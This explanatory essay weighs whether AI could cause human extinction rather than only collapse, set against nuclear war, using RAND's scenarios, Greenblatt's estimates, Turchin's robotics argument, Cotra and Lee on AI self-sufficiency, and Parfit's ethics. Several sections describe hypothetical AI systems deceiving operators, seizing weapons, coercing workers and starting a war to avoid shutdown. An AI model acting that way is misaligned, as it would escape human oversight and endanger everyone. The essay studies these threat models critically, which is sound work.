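The first step is well supported for today's nuclear arsenals, but that evidence doesn't apply to engineered diseases. The second step leaves out deaths that don't come from weapons and treats the killing as a single attack that either succeeds or fails. The third step is mostly a guess, because nobody knows what a much more capable AI could invent.

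### RAND's search for a counterexample

The best-known test of this argument is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

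One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove little, because the three researchers could examine only a few methods and chose three.

| Scenario | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads for a scattered population | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Isolated communities would cut themselves off | Possible, but the team couldn't tell whether it was likely |
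| Deliberate heating with powerful greenhouse gases | Making an enormous quantity without anyone noticing | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The team considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people making them, or it might gain unauthorized control of the weapons. But even an AI that could launch every warhead in all nine arsenals would most likely leave survivors. Vermeer argues that people are too dispersed, that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. This last point fits the fallout estimates, since crops and pasture cover about a third of the world's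 land and lethal fallout at realistic yields would cover at most about a tenth.

RAND's nuclear finding applies only to the warheads that exist now. It doesn't cover the much larger arsenals that Carl Shulman discusses, and this gap matters because an AI running a fast-growing economy might be able to build hundreds of thousands more warheads.

The other two scenarios gave the hypothesis less support. The team said the greenhouse gas scenario might falsify it. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of the right gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people, and that the world makes more than that mass of plastic each year. Hiding production on that scale would be very hard. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and within about a year they had traced much of it to eastern China. RAND's scenario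 involves more than ten thousand times as much gas, and a chemical industry of the necessary size would be conspicuous. So the scenario is physically possible, but people could probably stop it as long as they were still in charge.

Anyone who says RAND showed that AI can't kill everyone is therefore relying only on the nuclear result. Vermeer himself answers the question in his title by saying it isn't absurd to claim that AI could.

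### Four things an AI would need

RAND's team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

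The last requirement is there partly because somebody would have to go after the survivors once society had collapsed. Meeting it also depends on whether an AI could do without human industry. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

The requirements may be easier to meet than they look. For the disease scenario, the team thought an AI would need either human helpers or versatile robots. RAND has warned in a separate paper that a software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The authors also think that a capable attacker would probably combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody, and that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

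The team says that none of its scenarios could cause extinction unless somebody intended it. That is reasonable while people still govern the world, because they would notice the danger and try to stop it. After an AI takeover, people could no longer stop it, so extinction might not require intent.

### After a takeover there is no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that wanted power would likewise need only enough force, or enough influence over what people believe, to end resistance. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A commenter defending the article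 adds that the AI would have billions of years.

The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose an AI in full control never attacked anyone, but kept conditions bad enough for the population to shrink by 2% a year. It would take about 700 years for 8.2 billion people to fall below 5,000, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction. The AI wouldn't need a weapon that could reach the last survivors, because they would have nowhere to hide outside its control and the harmful conditions would never end. In a nuclear war, by contrast, the warheads run out within hours or days, and the people they missed can start to recover.

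The Observatory's historical case is weaker than it looks, though. The German occupation lasted only five years because foreign armies ended it. The same comment cites past genocides as evidence that killing a population is easy once somebody controls it. The occupiers of the Netherlands did murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews, but tens of thousands survived, many of them in hiding. Control made killing on that scale possible, but the killing was still incomplete when the occupation ended. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies, so it might have time to finish. But nobody has ever held that kind of power, so there is no historical evidence of how long it would last.

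The reply also makes the dispute depend on whether an AI could take control in the first place. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate people through news and social media until they no longer resisted, or hack banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do its work. It admits that this is speculative, and it says little about why an AI would want people dead afterwards. A sceptic can agree that control would make extinction possible and still doubt that an AI could get control or would use it to kill everyone.

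### Extinction as a side effect

People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by taking their land or by bringing in rats and pigs. Some writers expect AI systems to do the same to us. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a Californian AI safety group, makes this central to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If AI systems held all the power and expanded industry as fast as they could, he thinks people would die by default. The machines might boil the oceans, or take the living world apart for energy and materials.

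This sounds fanciful, but simple physics shows that industry could do it. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. That is about 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. A thousandfold increase would bring it to about 40 watts. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds only about 4 watts, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by roughly 3°C, so 40 watts could warm it by tens of degrees. At the 2% a year by which energy use has grown recently, a thousandfold increase would take about 350 years. If industry doubled every year, it would take ten. (The estimate assumes nuclear power or some other source that adds heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.)

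So no physical law guarantees that people could live alongside an industry that kept growing. Being scattered would not protect survivors, because the heat would reach all of them. We can't tell from the physics whether AI systems would pursue this kind of growth, or whether they would continue once they saw what it was doing to people.

The comparison with other species also has limits. The animals people have wiped out mostly had small ranges or were easy to hunt, while rats and cockroaches thrive in our cities. Humans are adaptable and live almost everywhere, like rats, but rats have never had to survive cities making the whole planet too hot for them.

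### Means that nobody can foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more sweeping answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task). They expect a superintelligence to use methods we can't predict. They argue that someone playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to guess its moves. *Extinction from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, similarly argues that people would most likely lose any contest with a superintelligence, whether economic, scientific, military or political.

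The chess comparison partly supports this, since stronger players often win with moves their opponents never considered. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces. Skill can't make up for every disadvantage, and a strong club player could beat the best program if the program started without its queen and both rooks. Chess programs can also practise by playing millions of games against themselves, while an inventor has to build things and test them. So it matters how many resources an AI would start with, and how far thinking can replace experiments.

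Both sides can cite the history of nuclear weapons. In 1895 no scientist could have described an atomic bomb, and fifty years later one destroyed Hiroshima. Anyone in 1895 who listed the known explosives and concluded that a single bomb could never destroy a city would have been wrong. But the invention took decades of experiments in many countries and then a wartime project that employed more than 100,000 people. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, so a few experts had twelve years' warning.

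A list of methods that wouldn't work can never refute a claim about methods nobody has thought of, but there could still be evidence about how likely such methods are. If AI systems designed new machines or materials that experts had thought impossible, and these worked at the first or second attempt, that would suggest that intelligence can replace a lot of slow experiment. If far more capable systems still needed about as many trials and as much equipment as human engineers do, sudden and unforeseeable weapons would look less likely. Superhuman results in games or pure mathematics are weaker evidence, since neither depends on equipment or materials. Physics could also rule out whole classes of weapon, as the cube-root law rules out covering the Earth with blast.

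People who expect a sudden AI takeover have done little to make their claims testable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that they tend to produce few concrete scenarios or risk models, because they concentrate on preventing superintelligence or making it safe. The Existential Risk Observatory concedes that the dispute depends on whether one finds a scenario plausible, and that calculations can do little to settle it. If so, neither side can be very confident, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

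Two of RAND's three scenarios used known methods, and the team couldn't rule out either. Unforeseen methods are therefore needed only to argue that extinction is nearly certain rather than just possible.

### Taking over without killing everyone

Many warnings about AI takeover don't depend on everyone dying. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He defined defeat as an outcome in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all, which includes cases where people survive in captivity.

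Karnofsky also argued that AI wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people. He assumed somebody would build the first AI system with human-level abilities around 2036. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so the same computers could then run several hundred million copies for a year, perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and bought more computers, they could come to outnumber us. He thought a large population of AIs would probably find human allies and places where people couldn't switch them off. His numbers depend on an estimate of computing costs that was already uncertain in 2022, and he assumed the systems would work together against us. But the argument doesn't depend on a weapon that reaches every island, so the evidence about survivors of nuclear war can't refute it.

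Later writers separate these outcomes more carefully. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves "strict" loss of control for permanent and total harm, such as extinction, and notes that people describe such scenarios less often than "bounded" ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption. A nuclear war set off by an AI's false warning might be an example. Nobody would be in charge afterwards, and survivors might eventually regain control of their own affairs, which people under a lasting AI takeover could not do.

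RAND has doubts about extinction but does not dismiss the danger of takeover. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats a loss of control as an emergency that governments should prepare for. People still conflate these outcomes in ordinary discussion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people in the industry use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization.

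### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems (systems whose behaviour goes badly against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power, about 50% of the people then alive would die on average. He puts the chance of literal extinction within 300 years at about 25%. Both figures assume that a takeover has happened, so they don't account for how likely one is. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

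| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems that actively want people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so across all cases he expects about half of people to die on average.

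The largest number in the table depends on how little an AI would give up by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. It might have picked up some concern for humans in training, or it might expect to meet other powerful beings, such as aliens, who would reward it for keeping us alive. Greenblatt also considers bargains between parties that can never communicate. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%. That gives a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%, that people survive the expansion for this reason. He raises this a little because the AI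 might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly.

Even a well-meaning motive could leave people badly off. Greenblatt notes that an AI might destroy the natural world and keep humans in a shelter. A small motive to spare people could also fail if rival AI systems were racing each other, if the AI was too hurried to accept a short delay, or if it never got round to acting on something it cared so little about. Such a motive would also do little to protect people whose deaths made the takeover itself easier.

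A reader who liked the structure of the argument put the chance that an AI that took over would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader's reason was that an AI that developers had made to care about people in the right way probably wouldn't have taken over. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5% lowers the chance of being spared from about 70% to 10%. His estimate of extinction therefore depends mostly on this one number, for which there is almost no evidence. Soares had argued for the grimmer view in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, where another reader replied that the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover was nearer 50% than 99%.

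The way people treat other animals supports both guesses. When only about two dozen California condors were left in the 1980s, biologists caught them all and bred them, and there are now more than 500. A small amount of human concern saved the condors, though they had no power over us and were of little use. But many other species died out in the same century because nobody tried to save them.

### Deaths that somebody intends, and deaths that nobody does

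RAND's scenarios all need an actor that wants everyone dead. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort AI catastrophes by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They point out that there are only five possibilities: nobody intends to kill, or the intent belongs to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. They tell a story about each for people who ask how it could happen.

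The following three stories don't involve an AI that hates humanity. In the first, nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots take over nearly all paid work and gain legal rights, including the right to vote. Landowners then find that solar panels and machinery pay better than crops. The few people who can still afford food have too little money or political power to object, and most of them starve. In the second, two countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and each small clash sets off a larger one until the war spreads around the world. In the third, robotics companies fight their own governments.

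But "omnicide" in this taxonomy includes the deaths of *almost* all humans, and the question here is whether AI would kill all of them. The automated war kills almost everyone, the fight between companies and governments kills most people, and in the first story most of the remaining people starve. Each story could end with more survivors than the worst nuclear war, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain what would happen to them. The war over automated borders looks like a collapse from which people might recover. The first story is more dangerous because the machines that took the farmland are still running, and survivors would have to find food in a world run for other purposes.

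Critch and Tsimerman also mean something different by intent than RAND's team does. They count a war as intentional if a government meant to kill some of its enemies and everyone else died as a result. RAND's team would say that nobody in such a war was aiming at extinction. So the two teams disagree less about intent than they seem to, except about cases where nobody wants anybody to die.

### What the nuclear evidence can and can't weaken

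This table applies the evidence about nuclear war to some common claims about AI.

| Claim | What the nuclear evidence does to it |
|---|---|
| An AI that seized today's warheads could kill everyone | Makes it very unlikely |
| An AI could kill everyone in a few days by some known method | Weakens it for nuclear weapons, but not for disease |
| An AI could start a war that ends industrial civilization | Supports it, if an AI could start the war |
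| An AI with lasting control could eventually kill everyone | Almost nothing |
| AI-run industry could make the Earth uninhabitable | Almost nothing |
| AI could take lasting control and leave people alive | Nothing, because nobody has to die |

The first two claims involve an attack that has to reach people before it ends, but AI systems that had taken over and could maintain themselves would have no time limit for finding survivors.

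*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear attack. This is a better comparison for harm that spreads gradually from one system to another. But even in the worst nuclear winter in the climate models, sunlight returns to normal after about ten years and people can farm again, whereas an AI takeover might never end.

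## Could an AI survive the collapse of industry?

In 2026 no AI system could survive the collapse of industry for long. People run the power stations, make the chips and mend the machines that AI depends on, so an AI that started an all-out nuclear war would probably destroy itself and leave some humans alive. An AI whose goal was to keep running would have a strong reason to leave industry intact until robots could do all of this work. Forecasters disagree about whether that point is closer to ten years away or fifty.

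AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that murdered all humans would also be killing itself. Power stations contain many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. By the group's figures, the processors in data centres last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

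A data centre cut off from the grid stops when its backup generators run out of diesel, usually within a few days. People need much less from industry to survive, so a collapse that left a hundred million of them alive could easily leave no working AI.

### Why Skynet attacked too early

Alexey Turchin, who writes about extinction risks, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that a hostile AI without robots could kill everyone and itself, or could rule the world by controlling people. To survive without people, it would first need machines that can run industry. Microscopic robots that copy themselves (nanotechnology) would suit it best, because it could build them secretly within weeks. For readers who doubt that such robots are possible, Turchin describes a slower plan in which the AI takes over one country through people it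 controls, builds a robot workforce there, and then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

In the discussion under the post, Turchin applied this to Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films that starts a nuclear war and sends robots after the survivors. He thought Skynet's real mistake was starting the war too soon, because the war destroyed the industry it needed to build robots. A real AI that fired today's warheads would have the same problem.

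The weak step in the slower plan is building the robot workforce. Turchin guesses that this might take about a year, but also says that the workforce must grow to roughly the size of the world economy. A country with 4% of the world's industry would have to double its output every eleven weeks to reach that size in a year. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), a rate that would double it every eight years. Turchin concedes that hiding the work could be difficult and that other countries might attack before the AI had finished.

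### Could a few robots rebuild?

Some people who replied to Turchin think an AI could manage without a working economy. In their scenario, everyone has died and one highly intelligent AI remains, running on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlling a robot or two. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty buildings and build crude new robots from car parts. Two robots become four, then eight, and the AI has as long as it needs to relearn how to make chips.

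Others reply that the robots would wear out long before they could make a chip. One commenter suspected that each robot built from scrap would be less precise and reliable than its builder, and that the work would wear out the original. If so, the outcome depends on how many working replacements a robot can build before it breaks down. With an average of 1.1, the robot population grows 2.6-fold in ten generations, and with 0.9 it shrinks to about a third. Starting with a thousand robots instead of two would protect the AI against accidents, but the population would still shrink if the average were below one.

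In a related exchange, a sceptic argued that the AI would lose power within two weeks, because grids fail quickly when nobody maintains them. Learning that the imagined AI had its own solar panels settled much of the disagreement, and the sceptic agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

An AI's electricity needs would depend on how much computing it does. Some commenters expect a single chip to be enough for a mind as capable as a person's, while others think controlling each robot could take 10,000 chips. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figures in the table are based on 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, and an average of 75 watts per rooftop solar panel over day and night. The last column is for sunlight at 35% of normal, as in the first six months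 of the worst nuclear winter that scientists have modelled in detail.

| Chips | Power | Solar panels in normal sunlight | Solar panels in a nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 kilowatts | 20 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 200,000 | 570,000 |
| 670,000 (one of the largest data centres) | 1 gigawatt | 13 million | 38 million |

The solar panels on one roof could therefore power one chip, if a robot could wire them to batteries. If each robot needs 10,000 chips, a gigawatt data centre could control fewer than 70 robots, far too few to rebuild an industry. Nobody knows whether a future AI would need closer to one chip per robot or 10,000, though today's systems need far more than one chip to run at their best.

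The typical lifetime of AI chips matters less than it first seems, because a few could last much longer. AI Impacts says five to seven years is typical, and its critics say decades. If ten million chips survived a collapse and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years, but about 400,000 would still work after thirty. This is somewhat optimistic, because old electronics fail more often, and the robots would have to find the chips and keep them cool and dry. Still, it suggests that an AI with its own electricity and reliable robots might have decades to learn to make replacement chips.

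An AI might also use simpler methods than today's manufacturers. Chip companies choose methods that make chips cheaply in huge numbers, but an AI with no competitors could accept a slower one. A commenter suggested drawing circuits with beams of electrons. The machines for this are much easier to build than ASML's lithography machines, and an AI could make up for their slowness by filling warehouses with them. But drawing circuits is only one of hundreds of steps in making a chip, and the process also requires extremely pure silicon, special gases and good vacuum pumps. Falling back on older designs would require far more chips. A leading processor of 1990 had about 1.2 million transistors, and a leading AI chip has about 200 billion, so matching the AI chip's transistor count would take more than 150,000 of the older processors.

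Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI would avoid all these difficulties. *One does not simply replace the humans* disputes his claim that such an AI would easily become independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the AI orders proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them into a microscopic factory. Living cells prove that tiny machines can copy themselves using common materials, but designing a new kind might take years of experiments, during which the AI would still need people and their power stations.

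### What robots can do in late 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that tests AI systems, proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. If AI systems wiped out humanity before reaching that milestone, she writes, they would be "taking themselves down with us".

She guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running, but says nobody has identified them. The 82 million survivors of a war that killed 99% of humanity might be enough people to do this, but few of them would be chip engineers and most would be busy finding food. A war that reached Taiwan and South Korea could destroy the most advanced chip factories and kill the people who understand them.

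Robots are still a long way from replacing those people. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025. Worldwide, there is about one for every 66 manufacturing employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Even in South Korea, which has the highest ratio, employees outnumber robots by more than nine to one. Most of these robots are mechanical arms that repeat a few movements, and people install, supply and repair them.

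Humanoid robots are meant to do a wider range of work in buildings designed for people. Chinese companies shipped about 18,000 of them in 2025 and expect to ship 62,500 in 2026, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. But *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

In the best-documented factory trial, a robot called Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina. It repeated one operation in a space that BMW had prepared for it. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* adds that humanoids slow down or stop when they meet a different part or an unexpected situation. Repair work consists largely of unexpected situations, so a test that the robot's maker published in September may be a better guide. Its robots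 had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% without training on a large set of data about human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The company's own figures show fast progress, but a power station couldn't rely on a robot that failed nearly half the time.

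Humanoid robots in Chinese factories have similar limits. At a car-parts plant, they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. The head of Aitu, which makes robots for clothing factories, admitted that its robots work at 20% to 30% of human efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). An engineering professor quoted in the same article said even tightening a screw was difficult for a humanoid, because the threads have to line up and some nuts are slightly the wrong size. Another Aitu manager said in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) that the robots cannot run a whole production process without people. Manufacturers have little reason to understate what their products can do, so these admissions are more convincing than the success rates they report.

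Power stations need fewer people for routine operation. Operators already control many dams, wind farms and solar farms remotely, and some sites are unstaffed for days. But crews still have to clear debris, replace failed parts and rebuild lines after storms.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years, debated this with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* His median forecast is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

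If Chinese robot shipments doubled every year from 62,500, they would pass 10 million a year in 2034, which is compatible with Cotra's forecast. Lee's main doubts are about the robots' hands and durability rather than their number. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week has to go back to the factory. He also thinks that if all the chip industry's workers disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart it, even with the machines and textbooks still there.

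Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that companies will train AI on the chip workers' skills because this would be profitable. AI systems might also learn new tasks quickly by trial and error. Lee's experience with delivery robots and driverless cars counts against her argument, because both spread much more slowly than he expected even after the technology worked. But those businesses had to win over customers or regulators, and AI companies would need to do less of this when automating their own suppliers. The factory evidence from 2026 makes five years look unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether Cotra's estimate of ten years or Lee's of fifty is closer.

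### When dependence offers no protection

Some AI systems might not care whether they survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. That is reasonable for an AI making its own plans, but an omnicidal person, who has already accepted their own death, could use an AI as a weapon. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents, since an AI could help start a war by passing on a false warning of a missile attack, without considering its own future.

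Vermeer's team thought extinction would require going after the survivors, which an AI couldn't do if it shut down along with the power grid. Such a war would therefore probably end in industrial collapse with people still alive.

Even an AI that wanted to survive might risk a war if it expected its developers to shut it down anyway. If it estimated a 5% chance of surviving by doing nothing and a 10% chance of surviving a collapse, war would look like the better option. In 2026 the actual chance of surviving a collapse is close to zero, but it will rise as robots improve, and an AI could overestimate it. The danger could therefore begin well before AI is fully self-sufficient.

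AI Impacts hopes that people would notice an AI practising the skills it needed to survive without them, such as making chips or maintaining a power grid. This is less reassuring if companies openly pay for the same work. A commenter on Turchin's post expected businesses to be happy to buy data centres that robots maintain, so an AI would not need to act in secret. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are still essential.

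An AI could also take over while it still needed human labour. It would then have a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them free. Lee imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them, because mines, forests and cables are spread all over the world. Cotra thinks thousands could plausibly be enough, and an AI could bribe or coerce a group that small much more easily. Needing those workers would not give the AI a reason to spare the other eight billion people.

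## Does the difference justify ranking AI risk above nuclear risk?

The difference between collapse and extinction justifies ranking AI above nuclear war if extinction is much worse than its death toll alone would make it, and if forecasters are roughly right about the odds. Someone who counts only deaths could put either risk first, depending on whose forecasts they trust. A nuclear war might make an AI catastrophe more likely, which makes the two harder to rank as separate risks.

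### Parfit's second gap

The usual case for ranking AI risk above nuclear risk starts by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of its possible history is still ahead.

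Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. The second group cares less about total happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would regret that the greatest achievements never came.

If the population stayed at 8.2 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year, or 10¹⁷ in a billion years. The 82 million survivors of a war that killed 99% of people are few compared with that number, so they matter mainly because those future people could descend from them.

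The argument therefore depends on how likely their descendants are to recover. Let *N* be the value of the lives of everyone now alive, *F* the value of the whole future, and *q* the chance that the 99% war causes a permanent collapse that loses nearly all of *F*. The first gap is then 0.99*N* + *qF*, and the second is 0.01*N* + (1 − *q*)*F*. If *F* is vastly larger than *N*, the second gap is about (1 − *q*)/*q* times the first, so it is larger whenever *q* is below a half. It is about 99 times as large if the chance of permanent collapse is 1%, but only nine times as large if the chance is 10%. So the second gap is "very much greater" only if recovery is likely, and recovery is less certain than survival.

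The future also has to be long and worth living in. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries, and about 60 billion people would be born in that time. The second gap would still be larger than the first if recovery was likely, but it would be more than a million times smaller than the billion-year figure implies. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this objection. If someone thinks the present danger is high and the future is enormously valuable, they have to expect the danger to fall close to zero fairly soon, as Ord does.

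### Who loses if nobody is born?

Some philosophers deny that people who never exist count morally. Nobody would be there to miss the lost future, so it is hard to say whom the loss would harm. On this view, extinction is bad because of the deaths, so killing everyone is only about 1% worse than killing 99% of people.

Parfit (2017) called the principles behind this view "deeply mistaken" but conceded that they were "not obviously mistaken", because we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one. In 1984 he had pointed out that a large change of policy also changes who is later born. If a reckless energy policy causes a disaster in three hundred years, the victims might never have existed under a safer policy, so we can't easily say that the reckless one made them worse off. Parfit was sure there was an objection to such a policy, but admitted he hadn't found a principle that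 explained it and avoided absurd conclusions elsewhere. His claim that future people count is plausible, but philosophers still haven't agreed on a principle to support it.

A different objection applies to AI in particular. If AI systems replaced humanity and had good lives, a utilitarian might not consider the future lost. Vasco Grilo, a utilitarian who writes about charitable spending, says that being outcompeted by AI would not necessarily be bad. This is a weak reason for comfort, because nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy. But anyone who claims that a future without humans would have no value would need to argue for that separately.

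### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Some participants read an altered version. The table shows the share who thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater.

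| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors go on to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

As Parfit guessed, most people in all three samples thought the first gap was greater. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra result fits this conclusion, because people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterility result is less certain, because the difference between the sterility and plain versions was not statistically significant among Americans.

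The reminder is the most informative version. It roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, so many people evidently hadn't thought about the future. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with him after reading that extinction would leave humanity no future. Some of them may believe that the deaths matter more. The "wonderful future" version got large majorities to agree by promising both recovery and a world without war or sadness, both of which Parfit's argument has to establish.

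The researchers chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more believable. With 80%, the first gap is four times as large as the second in deaths, compared with 99 times in Parfit's version, so even fewer people might have agreed with him if the study had used his numbers. In a small separate sample of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% chose the second gap in the plain version. So people who work on these risks start from a moral view that most of the public doesn't share, at least before thinking about it.

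The public takes extinction seriously. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But when Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve first place.

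In a later experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Participants evidently didn't set their priorities by multiplying probability by stakes, the method used in most arguments for putting AI first.

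### The odds side by side

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He said these rough figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. But his figures also include unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny, so they are not estimates of extinction alone.

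The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separately about catastrophe (at least 10% of people dead) and extinction. These are its median forecasts for the period to 2100 and the ratios calculated from them.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
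| Extinctions per 100 nuclear catastrophes | 2 | 7 |
| Extinctions per 100 AI catastrophes | 18 | 25 |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Their ranking therefore depends on which outcome someone cares about. The experts ranked AI higher for both outcomes. The ratios are approximate, because the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people, and different specialists answered the nuclear and AI questions. The 0.55% figure comes from only 13 nuclear specialists.

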